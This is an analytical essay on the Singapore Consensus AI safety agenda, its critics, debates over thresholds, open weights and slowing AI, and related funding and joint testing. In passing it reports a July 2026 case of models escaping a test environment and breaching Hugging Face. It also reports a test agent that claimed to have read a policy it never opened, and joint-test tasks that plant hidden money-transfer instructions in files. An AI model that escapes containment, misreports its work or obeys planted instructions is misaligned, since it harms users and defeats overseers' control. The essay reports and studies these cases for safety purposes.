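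The agenda calls ethical and legal alignment a "challenging sociotechnical problem" and asks for interdisciplinary work on AI's effects on society. But it includes other disciplines mostly to help with questions that computer scientists have already framed.

O'Brien and colleagues kept the scope narrow because they wanted to compare interventions of one kind and leave governance to later surveys. This makes the ratings easier to interpret, but a funder can't use them to decide whether $10 million would do more good if spent on research on monitoring AI agents or on research on how to make companies monitor them.

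### The case for a wider field

The objection to a technical agenda is older than the Singapore Consensus. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* as Britain prepared to host an AI safety summit, Lazar and Nelson (2023) called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is a sociologist who had been acting director of the White House science office. They pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI.

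"Only" is too strong, because some technical measures reduce a danger whatever the surrounding institutions are like. For example, removing text about biological weapons from a model's training data makes it harder for anyone to restore that knowledge later. But a developer still has to choose to remove the text, and that choice depends on competition, law and management. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that technical research achieves little unless somebody also studies why companies do or don't use it.

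*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues instead that researchers should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, and that work on bias, misinformation and privacy therefore belongs to AI safety as much as work on advanced systems does. A drafting committee could meet that objection by adding technical topics to its list, but this would not satisfy Lazar and Nelson, who want different methods as well as more topics.

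Some people oppose widening the field. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, complained that a broader definition confuses the survival of civilisation with arguments about diversity in AI-generated pictures. His example is a caricature of research on bias, which also concerns loans, jobs and medical care. But a list that covers every harm is less useful to a funder who wants to prevent catastrophes, especially if the list is unranked.

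In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what AI safety research already covers. They worried that people had come to equate the field with preventing human extinction, which could put off researchers with other motives, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt the extinction risk against safety measures in general. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and screened about 2,800 results by hand. That left 383 papers, which they sorted by the kind of risk each addressed.

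Of the eight groups of papers, the largest dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a model give wrong answers, and the second largest with a lack of monitoring. Papers about existential risk fell within the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues a long tradition of engineering safety, as in aviation and medicine, and that the field should welcome people with many different motives.

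Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method influenced this result. They searched for variations of "safe", "robust" and "align", which would find many papers on noisy data but could miss work that uses only words such as "discrimination" or "accountability". They also excluded papers about one particular application, which probably removed many studies of policing, hiring or welfare. But they also left out most preprints and all online forums, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. The review is good evidence that safety researchers have varied concerns, but much weaker evidence of varied disciplines, because most of the methods it describes are algorithms, simulations and tests, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh leave the meaning of "sociotechnical AI safety" open.

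### How separate are AI ethics and AI safety research?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure the divide that Stix and Maas had described. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 computing conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then checked the results with a language model, which left 6,442 relevant papers. About 45% used only the listed safety terms, 46% only the listed ethics terms and 9.5% both.

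Among people with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, well above the roughly 51% that Roytburg and Miller's published rates imply for partners picked at random. The separation also appeared in longer chains of co-authors. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels.

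The headline figure of 83.1% may overstate how divided the field is, however. Just over half of the 4,564 authors in this analysis had used both vocabularies across their papers, and it isn't clear how the calculation treated them. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed within their own community. Those rates combine to give 83.1% only if every collaboration joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. The calculation therefore seems either to omit the authors who work on both subjects or to assign each of them to one side. If it omits them, 83.1% describes only the specialists, and the field as a whole is less divided.

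Roytburg and Miller also found that contact between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence exists because a few prolific authors ordinarily link everyone else.

All 12 conferences are in computing, though two specialise in ethics, fairness and society and attract some lawyers and social scientists. The study therefore mostly measures a divide among people who already publish in computer science. It can't measure the divide between AI safety researchers and lawyers who write in law reviews or sociologists who write books, which may well be wider.

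Roytburg and Miller link the divide to complaints from both communities. Ethics researchers object that attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts money and talent from helping people AI already harms. Engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. The Singapore Consensus does little to address the complaint about money because it doesn't allocate funding, and its technical scope is largely in line with the engineers' complaint.

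They also argue that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness, citing the first *International AI Safety Report*, which was the main source for the Singapore Consensus. This goes too far, since that report has a section on bias. Published criticism of the Singapore Consensus itself is scarce. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the Consensus intentionally leaves out political questions, but this is more a description than an objection. The scarcity of criticism doesn't show that other disciplines accept the agenda, since many of their members may never have read it.

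### New topics and new methods in 2026

The organisers' best reply is that they never presented technical work as enough. The 2026 edition stresses this more than the first. Its conclusion says that technical solutions alone will be "far from sufficient" and that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck. It adds that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives were too weak to prevent them.

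That admission supports Lazar and Nelson's argument better than anything in their own article. If companies already have a remedy and don't use it, the missing knowledge is about incentives, liability and management. The 2026 writers do ask for research on why organisations fail to apply safeguards. For sexual images of children, they describe the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacles as standardisation and adoption. But comparing ways to overcome those obstacles, such as making companies liable, is policy research, which is outside their scope.

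Child safety and mental health are two of the seven policy areas in the 2026 edition, and societal resilience has a part of its own. Some of this material brings in methods from other disciplines:

| Topic in 2026 | Method from another discipline | A question still outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users' mental health | Trials that start small and expand gradually, as in medicine | Should companies sell emotional companionship to teenagers? |
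| Sexual deepfakes of children | Surveys of how many children are affected | Who should compensate the victims? |
| AI agents in the economy | Design of markets, contracts and reputation systems | What do firms owe to workers whom agents replace? |
| Conflicting views of how AI should behave | Voting and legal analysis | Who decides which systems the public can vote on? |

The second edition does draw on other disciplines' methods, listed in the middle column, mainly for measuring effects and designing institutions. A psychologist who runs a careful trial could discover that a chatbot deepens users' delusions, which a standard test of the model might miss. Economists and lawyers who design rules for AI agents would have real influence over how those agents behave.

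The paper makes less use of disciplines that study what people are owed, or of methods that let affected people choose the research question. The writers seem aware of this, as they warn against "pluralism washing", in which a technical method for including many viewpoints distracts from deeper problems of bias and power. They also note that billions of people who don't use generative AI had no part in the conversation. But the entries read mostly as requests for better tools and measurements.

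### Would other experts write the same list?

The Singapore Consensus kept most of its original topics in 2026, even though only about 35 of the 115 people listed that year had contributed in 2025. But the newcomers came from similar kinds of organisations and were commenting on an existing text. The Singapore Conference on AI also called its results a "living document" open to views from the global research community, but those views would likewise be responses to a text that was already written.

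The IAPS respondents were a different group with a different list of topics, and they also valued evaluation and monitoring. This is useful evidence that the priorities don't depend on who went to Singapore, but so few respondents came from other disciplines that it doesn't show what researchers in those fields would prioritize.

Sociotechnical work comes closer to a real test of agreement. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges that different communities have clashed over priorities and solutions, but finds considerable overlap in the outcomes they want from AI. That overlap doesn't establish agreement on research priorities, however, and the test is also limited because the agenda aims to extend existing AI safety work rather than start from scratch.

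Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups of people fairly. They would also use interpretability methods to audit systems for bias. A broader group could therefore keep evaluation near the top of the list but change what the evaluations measure. Formal verification might rank lower, since it is of little use to someone whose main concern is whether anyone can appeal against a computer's decision.

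A direct test would be fairly cheap. Organisers could ask a few dozen lawyers, sociologists, doctors and representatives of affected groups to write their own priorities before they see the Singapore Consensus, and then ask them and the original participants to rate the combined list. If the newcomers put evaluation and incident reporting near the top, the agreement would extend well beyond the people who made it. If they put rights of appeal and compensation first, a funder would know that the current consensus depends heavily on who took part.

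## Which decisions bring the dispute over risks back?

Experts can agree to fund a test of whether an AI model helps people carry out cyberattacks without agreeing on how dangerous such attacks are. But whoever uses the results to decide whether to release the model has to judge that danger. Disagreement about risks also matters when people decide whether to publish a model's parameters, fund safety research that also makes AI more capable, or slow AI development. Research can inform all four decisions, but people still have to judge how much of one harm they would accept to avoid another.

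### Choosing a risk threshold

A risk threshold is a level of measured capability or risk at which people expect a developer or government to act. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, which "may be considered an unacceptable risk". It calls for research on practical thresholds and lists carefully defined thresholds among the areas where competitors could have a mutual interest. Researchers can measure how much help a model gives, but someone still has to decide how much help is substantial and what makes the risk unacceptable.

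Bengio and colleagues also write that risk assessments serve to prioritise risks, a statement they kept from the Singapore Conference on AI's 2025 text. The research on the agenda is meant to produce the measurements that people would need to rank risks, so the agenda doesn't replace a ranking. If the research succeeds, the contributors will face the question of how to rank the risks, which they left open when they agreed on the list.

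Suppose researchers agree that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%. That amounts to 10 extra deaths a year on average. They also agree that the model would help doctors save 50 lives a year. One official approves the release because the model would save more lives than it would take on average. Another refuses on the grounds that a disaster that kills 10,000 people at once does more damage to a society than the same number of separate deaths, and that the people at risk never consented. The officials agree on the estimates, so more precise estimates would help resolve their dispute only if the numbers changed a great deal.

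Real estimates are far less certain than this. Bengio and colleagues note that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the harm a model could do. A cautious regulator will therefore set the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous and will sometimes hold back a harmless model, while a less cautious regulator will sometimes allow a dangerous one. The 2025 text presents better measurement as a way to reduce the need for large safety margins. Until measurement improves, the size of the margin depends on which mistake the regulator thinks is worse.

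People also agree more easily that limits should exist than on what the limits should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported in September 2025 that more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had called for international red lines on AI by the end of 2026. They didn't specify the lines in their statement. Signatories of an earlier statement had called for bans on AI systems that copy themselves autonomously, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or deliberately underperform in tests. Many people signed both statements, including Ya-Qin Zhang, who sat on the Singapore committee in 2025 and 2026, so at least some of those who signed the vaguer one had particular limits in mind.

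The US government, by contrast, complained in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. A precise threshold would address the vagueness, but it might strengthen the complaint about burdens, since companies would know exactly which models they couldn't release.

Companies can also move a threshold after they reach it. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI companies recently revised their safety frameworks when their models crossed earlier thresholds or when new regulations took effect. Such a revision may reflect better evidence, or the company may have been unwilling to do what its own rule required. Outsiders could tell the difference more easily if companies stated in advance what evidence would justify a change.

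### Publishing a model's weights

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model after discovering a problem. It loses that control once it publishes the model's weights (its parameters), because it can't recall the copies other people download. Bengio and colleagues also see advantages in publishing, since open-weight models spread power more widely and are easier for outside researchers to study. They conclude that some models might enable serious misuse if published, even with safeguards, while keeping others private might hinder science or concentrate power. They don't say which existing models belong in which group.

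The 2026 contributors included staff from Alibaba, which has published the weights of many Qwen models, and from Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private. People from both companies could support the same research on safeguards even though their employers make different decisions about releasing weights.

This disagreement became more visible in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, prominent people in the industry then came together to support open-weight models, while others opposed them. Supporters can point out that OpenAI keeps the weights of these models private, which did not prevent the attack. Opponents can reply that OpenAI was at least able to shut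 the models down.

A risk ranking would not settle whether to publish a model's weights either. The Delphi panel rated weapons and cyberattacks almost exactly as severe as power centralisation. Publishing weights probably increases the risk of weapons and cyberattacks and reduces the risk of power centralisation. Even if one risk were clearly worse, the decision would also depend on how much a particular release changed each risk.

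Research can inform the decision to publish a model. Before publishing, a developer can retrain a copy on harmful material to find out how dangerous a criminal could make it, though Bengio and colleagues say this is uncommon. They also report that the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. If researchers raised that to 10,000 steps, someone who mainly fears amateurs might accept publication, but someone who fears governments or well-funded groups probably would not, because those attackers could afford the extra computing time.

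Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. A developer that keeps its weights private may therefore give everyone else only a few months to prepare before another developer publishes a similar model. That could be long enough to repair vulnerable software but too short to prepare hospitals for a pandemic. The value of the delay depends on which attack people worry about, and on how much they object to a few companies having the technology to themselves in the meantime.

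### Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Both editions of the Singapore Consensus cover research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Because of the word "merely", this includes research that does both, as much research on AI agents does. Bengio and colleagues describe concerns about agents' reliability and security as a leading obstacle to their adoption, so progress on these problems would encourage companies to use more agents.

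Suppose agents make a harmful mistake in one task out of 1,000, and companies give them a million tasks a year. The agents will make 1,000 harmful mistakes a year. Researchers then halve the error rate, and companies respond by giving agents three million tasks a year, so the number of harmful mistakes rises to 1,500. If a typical mistake is a wrong hotel booking, many people would accept 500 more of them in return for two million more tasks. They would be less willing if a mistake could shut down a power station.

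The dispute is sharper over scalable oversight (supervising highly capable AI systems), which IAPS recommended to funders. Bengio and colleagues keep it on their agenda despite their concern that companies could misuse it. They warn against using safety to justify research that provides no net safety benefit, or "safetywashing", a term they take from a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues.

The main argument for funding this work is that companies will probably build more capable systems anyway and will need some way to check them. Developers already use AI to supervise other AI internally, and nobody has verified that the supervising systems are trustworthy. The argument against is that the lack of a reliable method may be one of the few things that would make a company wait. The two sides disagree about what companies would do without the research, which no laboratory experiment can measure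 directly.

Experts may also disagree about whether a research project does harm by making AI more capable. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI will think it does, while someone who sees AI as a controllable tool will usually consider faster progress a benefit. Both could accept all of the project's experimental results and still disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

A funder could avoid much of this argument by choosing work that adds little to AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues suggest, for example, that developers share filters that remove weapons instructions and sexual images of children from training data, because no developer benefits from that material. But a programme limited to such projects would leave out much of the research on agents and oversight, which the 2026 edition treats as urgent.

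### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. It had 1,171 signatories by 29 July and passed 1,200 soon afterwards. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that automation might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the letter asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules that would allow the world to "deliberately pace" such development.

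The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Dawn Song, who sat on both Singapore committees, signed as a vice president at Meta. The letter did not call for a pause or for slowing today's models (Business Standard, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, attributes the letter's wide support to its wording. The letter separates preparing to intervene from intervening, avoids words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and doesn't spell out the worst dangers. People could therefore sign it without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Mowshowitz strongly supports the letter and would have preferred more explicit warnings, so he had no reason to exaggerate how little it commits its signatories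 to.

The signatories' own comments, some of which The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes, confirm that they wanted different things:

| Signatory | Employer | View |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao | OpenAI | Companies and countries must coordinate to slow down in order to survive |
| John Schulman | Thinking Machines | The letter spreads awareness that coordination may be necessary, and companies should start designing it voluntarily |
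| Joshua Achiam | OpenAI | It is unclear what form the tools should take, and they should not become excessive |
| Danny Sawyer | Google | Deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but a plan is better than panic in a crisis |

Gao and Sawyer disagree about whether slowing down would be wise, but both want the option. This is close to what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Their agreement is also substantive, because governments could not build the tools for slowing down overnight. Song argues in her comment on the letter that nobody can reliably build these capabilities during a crisis.

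Support for the option still depends partly on how dangerous people think AI is. Suppose the tools cost 50 units to build and would prevent 1,000 units of harm if the world ever needed them. Someone who sees a 10% chance of needing them would value them at 100 units and build them, while someone who sees a 1% chance would value them at 10 units and not build them. A person who expects governments to misuse the tools might want to prevent anyone from building them, even if they cost nothing.

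The Singapore agenda includes some of the research that such tools would require, including ways to measure automated AI research. Bengio and colleagues also discuss mechanisms built into computer chips that could prove who is running what, and how much, without revealing trade secrets. With these measurements and chip mechanisms, governments could check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down. But governments would first have to choose the level of automation at which the promise took effect, and Gao would presumably choose a much lower level than Sawyer.

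The employees' signatures didn't commit their companies. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement, and that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing AI development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment, although its chief AI scientist had signed.

### The September 2026 declaration

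Two months later, political leaders made a similar request. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president launched with Norway's prime minister on 21 September, had 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

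The declaration doesn't name those thresholds or specify what the states would do after meeting. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it is not binding and that governments would still have to negotiate the details. The declaration also doesn't call outright for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A leader who wants to stop development at some threshold and one who only wants to hold a meeting could therefore both sign it.

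The United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based, were absent from the launch, as were Britain and France. An institution without the United States and China could set standards, but it would have difficulty inspecting those companies. We can't infer from their absence which parts of the text they objected to, if any. The day before the launch, American and Chinese officials had promised further talks on AI safety. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, believes both countries would benefit from safeguards, according to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, a Korean news report on his interview with Politico. He would prefer a new UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea simply because it involves the UN.

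The Singapore Consensus includes testing standards and incident reports among the areas where rivals would lose little by sharing. The declaration called for both, but the two main rivals did not join it. Governments evidently consider more than what they would lose technically by sharing, such as who would run the institution and whether it could later restrict them.

### Arguments against slowing down

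Some opponents of a slowdown think it is impossible. According to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN on 27 September that it was "too late to call for a halt" because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. The country's prime minister had signed the declaration days earlier. Balakrishnan wants countries to keep investing in AI while they build safeguards, and suggests they start with scientific cooperation even if they disagree about governance.

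This argument is about what countries will do, and it leaves open whether a slowdown would be good if they could arrange one. The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* also start from rivalry, but conclude that the world needs tools that let everyone slow down together. The difficulty with that plan, as Balakrishnan himself points out, is that governments don't trust one another. Verification could reduce the need for trust, but governments would first have to agree to let others check on them.

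Other opponents doubt that recent incidents show a danger large enough to justify slower progress. In October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computing with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports his view that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risk. The article quotes no estimate of that risk from either side.

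LeCun may be right about the engineering but wrong about the risk. A badly secured test environment is an engineering failure, but it does far more damage when the model inside can find the fault and exploit it. Better containment would help on either view. If the failures are ordinary, companies can fix them and continue, but fixing each fault will not be enough if models' ability to escape is improving faster than containment. Testing successive models against the same containment methods could help show which is the case.

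Amodei called on AI companies to slow down on 12 September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk supported him. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that critics suspect the leading companies of wanting to limit competition, or to reduce spending before they sell shares to the public. Both motives are plausible, but a company can profit from a rule that also protects people, so the suspicion is a better reason to examine how a slowdown would work than to reject it. A limit that applies only to the most advanced systems would restrict the leaders most, while an expensive licence for every developer would protect them from newcomers.

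Slowing down would also delay whatever good AI can do, including medical advances. In the AI Impacts survey, similar shares of AI researchers preferred faster and slower progress. Someone who expects large benefits soon and a small chance of catastrophe will think a year's delay would cause more deaths than it prevents. Better forecasts of the benefits and the chance of catastrophe could narrow this disagreement, but people would still differ on how much risk to future generations they would accept to help patients alive now.

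### Who bears the cost of acting?

An agreement is more convincing if people act on it when that means giving something up. The 2026 Singapore Consensus provides some discouraging evidence. In the summary, Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented "many" recent AI incidents. In the main text, they write that this was likely true of "some", and they don't give a count. The methods they mention include monitoring and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

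Hindsight makes these incidents look easier to prevent than they were, because a company can't know in advance which of many precautions will matter. Some failures also resulted from poor measurement. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that a version of its GPT-4o model was so agreeable that it affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Better research might have prevented that failure. But when a company had a suitable method and did not use it, another agreement to study methods would have made little difference.

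Disagreement about risk is only one possible reason for such inaction. Managers may have thought the harm was unlikely, in which case evidence about the risk could change their minds. Or they may have expected the harm and decided not to delay a product, because the company would have paid for the delay while other people suffered the harm. In that case, legal liability or regulation may be needed. Or an employee may have noticed the problem but had no one to report it to, in which case the company may need a better internal process. A perfect risk ranking would not help much in the last two cases.

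*Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to act but set no limits on the signatories' own companies, so most employees who signed it gave up little. Schulman's suggestion that companies begin voluntarily would require a greater sacrifice. Amodei is one of the few signatories who could order it, because he can decide to delay his company's models. The leaders who signed the September declaration could require independent testing of advanced models before companies sell them in their countries, even if some products then arrived months late or not at all.

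## What have governments, funders and laboratories done with these agendas?

Since the first edition of the Singapore Consensus appeared on 8 May 2025, governments and companies have funded research and run joint tests on many of its topics, but it is much harder to show that the Consensus prompted this work. The clearest citation comes from Singapore's own prime minister. The UK's main new research fund does not mention the Consensus in its grant announcements, and most of the other programmes began before it was published.

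A citation shows that somebody knew about the Consensus, but not that it changed what they did. If a programme covers the same topics without citing it, the funder may have taken them from the Consensus or from elsewhere. Another source is often plausible because the Singapore Conference on AI built its list partly from agendas by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic and OpenAI, and all three later backed the same research fund. A programme announced before May 2025 would have gone ahead without the Consensus.

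### Singapore's incident-reporting pilot

On 28 October 2026, at an online meeting with leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, he suggested that countries first agree on common incident categories and on what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely. Participation could be voluntary, as CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports, and small groups of interested countries from different regions would develop the tools.

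Wong took the idea from aviation, where airlines report near misses as well as accidents. Most information about the safety of advanced models comes from their developers, but governments and businesses that use the models also encounter failures. Existing rules may not require anyone to report failures that hurt nobody.

Wong named the Singapore Consensus among the existing work that countries should build on, and both of its editions call for shared incident records. But this is weak evidence of its influence, because Wong would probably have made a similar proposal without it. Singapore organised the meetings that produced the Consensus, so Wong, as prime minister, had a reason to promote it. The September declaration had already asked for shared reporting, and recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google gave governments an obvious motive to want it. Neither news report mentions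 a budget, a start date or any country that has agreed to join.

Choosing the categories for an incident-reporting scheme could be difficult. At a forum in September, Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, said that bad people using capable models are probably a worse danger today than models escaping control. Zhang Hongjiang of Tsinghua University, on the same panel, was more concerned about models' ability to deceive and evolve (The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026)). Both could support a reporting scheme, but one designed around criminals might have no category for the kind of incident that would interest Zhang most, such as a model misleading its testers without harming anyone.

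### Joint tests of AI agents

National AI safety institutes test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third round, which involved eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on cyberattacks.

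The fraud and leakage tests each had 79 tasks, in up to nine languages. Some tasks openly asked an agent to do something harmful, such as find a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group contained ambiguous requests, such as one to send information to someone who shared a name with other people in the address book.

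The institutes chose fraud and leakage after looking at earlier research and at common problems, such as criminals using AI to write phishing emails. They didn't need to decide whether fraud was worse than biological weapons. Their main aim was to learn how to test agents, which matches the Consensus's call for better evaluation methods. But they largely reused the method of their second exercise, so this round would probably have happened without the Consensus.

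Singapore and South Korea then examined leaks that happen when nobody is attacking the agent. They gave three models ordinary office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund, and checked whether the agent did the job correctly and handled private data properly. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran 11 scenarios ten times per model, making 660 runs in all. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives these results:

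| Model | Fully correct and safe runs, Singapore | Fully correct and safe runs, South Korea | Safety checks that never applied, Singapore | Safety checks that never applied, South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: larger, closed weights | 39.4% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| B: larger, open weights | 13.6% | 2.9% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| C: smaller, open weights | 2.1% | 0% | 26.0% | 82.0% |

The last two columns matter because an incompetent agent can look safe. If an agent never manages to send an email, it can't put a password in one. In the Korean tests, Model C passed about 60% of the safety checks that applied, about the same as Model B, but more than four-fifths of its checks never applied.

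The institutes ranked the models in the same order but disagreed on how well each one performed. They attribute the disagreement to differences in their test environments and in the software that connected the models to their tools. If a regulator required an agent to be fully correct and safe in at least a quarter of runs, Model A would pass in Singapore and fail in South Korea. The institutes also used another AI model to grade the runs, and human reviewers disagreed with 18% of its safety scores in the sample they checked. These results support the experts who wanted more research on evaluation methods, because a risk threshold is of little use if two competent laboratories can't agree on whether a model exceeds it.

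Some failures were strange. One agent got an error when it tried to open the company's data-sharing policy, but claimed to have read it, invented a policy and followed it.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports the study more fully, covering 12 tasks. It adds two types of failure, in which an agent collects more information than it needs or opens records outside its task. None of the three agents was fully correct and safe on every task. Baek and colleagues trace the study to the network's earlier exercise, in which agents mishandled private data after harmless requests. The study matches the agenda, but there is no sign that the agenda led to it, and Singapore AISI's January account does not mention the Consensus.

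Neither the United States nor China took part in these tests. The tests show that friendly governments can share test designs and compare results, but provide no evidence on whether rivals would.

### New research funding

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, twelve weeks after the Consensus appeared, with more than £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The fund pays for research on making AI systems follow human intentions and remain under human control. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. New partners later raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded grants to 60 projects. The grants average about £450,000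 each.

The fund's subject matches the Consensus well, but the fund would probably have existed without it. If the Consensus had prompted the fund, its organisers would have had to assemble nine outside backers in twelve weeks, which would have been unusually quick. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that the White House had called for similar funding a week before the launch. The UK government also had its own reasons, including public trust in AI and British competitiveness. For ideas, applicants could consult lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, which UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* recommends without mentioning the Singapore Consensus. Yoshua Bengio sat on the Consensus's planning committee and the fund's advisory board, so ideas may have passed between the two in either direction without a citation.

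UK AISI expected to open a second round of funding in summer 2026. It later said in a notice, *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it planned other academic grants. The second edition of the Consensus called for more safety funding, but this has not led to a second round of the fund that best fits that call.

Other British grants came too early for the Consensus to have influenced their launch. UK AISI opened its Challenge Fund, which covers subjects such as cyberattacks and AI misuse, on 5 March 2025 (UK AISI's *Grants*). By late April it had also chosen 20 projects on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other systems from AI failures (UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*). The Consensus gave societal resilience a full part only a year later, in its second edition.

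Singapore has also offered to fund research that the technical scope of the Consensus largely leaves out. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025), a call for joint proposals published eleven days before the Singapore conference, offered each team up to S$1.2 million, including up to S$300,000 for experts in the social sciences, humanities and arts. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a post by Singaporean officials, presents the Consensus as a roadmap for governments, but the activities the post describes, such as regional guides on AI ethics, already existed.

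In January 2026, Singapore announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research through 2030. Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) lists "responsible AI" as one of several priorities but gives no separate amount for it. By contrast, a national programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI has a stated budget of S$120 million (National Research Foundation's *NRF announces eight inaugural projects under the AI-for-Science (AI4S) Initiative* (2026)). Without a figure for safety, we can't tell whether Singapore's spending on it rose after the Consensus.

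The large AI companies and several philanthropic partners also set up a joint fund in late 2023, with more than $10 million. The projects listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* include a study of how much AI helps people carry out a task and tests of agents' hacking abilities. Both closely match the Consensus's section on risk assessment, but the fund was set up about 18 months before the Consensus.

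### Did funders have to rank the hazards?

The programmes can be compared with the agenda's four parts, though the match is approximate:

| Programme | Began or announced | Money | Closest part of the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (companies and philanthropies) | Late 2023 | Over $10 million | Risk assessment |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | March 2025 | £50,000–£200,000 per project | Development and control |
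| Systemic Safety Grants (UK) | By April 2025 | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Societal resilience |
| AI Research-Governance (Singapore) | April 2025 | Up to S$1.2 million per proposal | Partly outside its scope |
| Alignment Project (UK and partners) | July 2025 | £27 million | Development and control |

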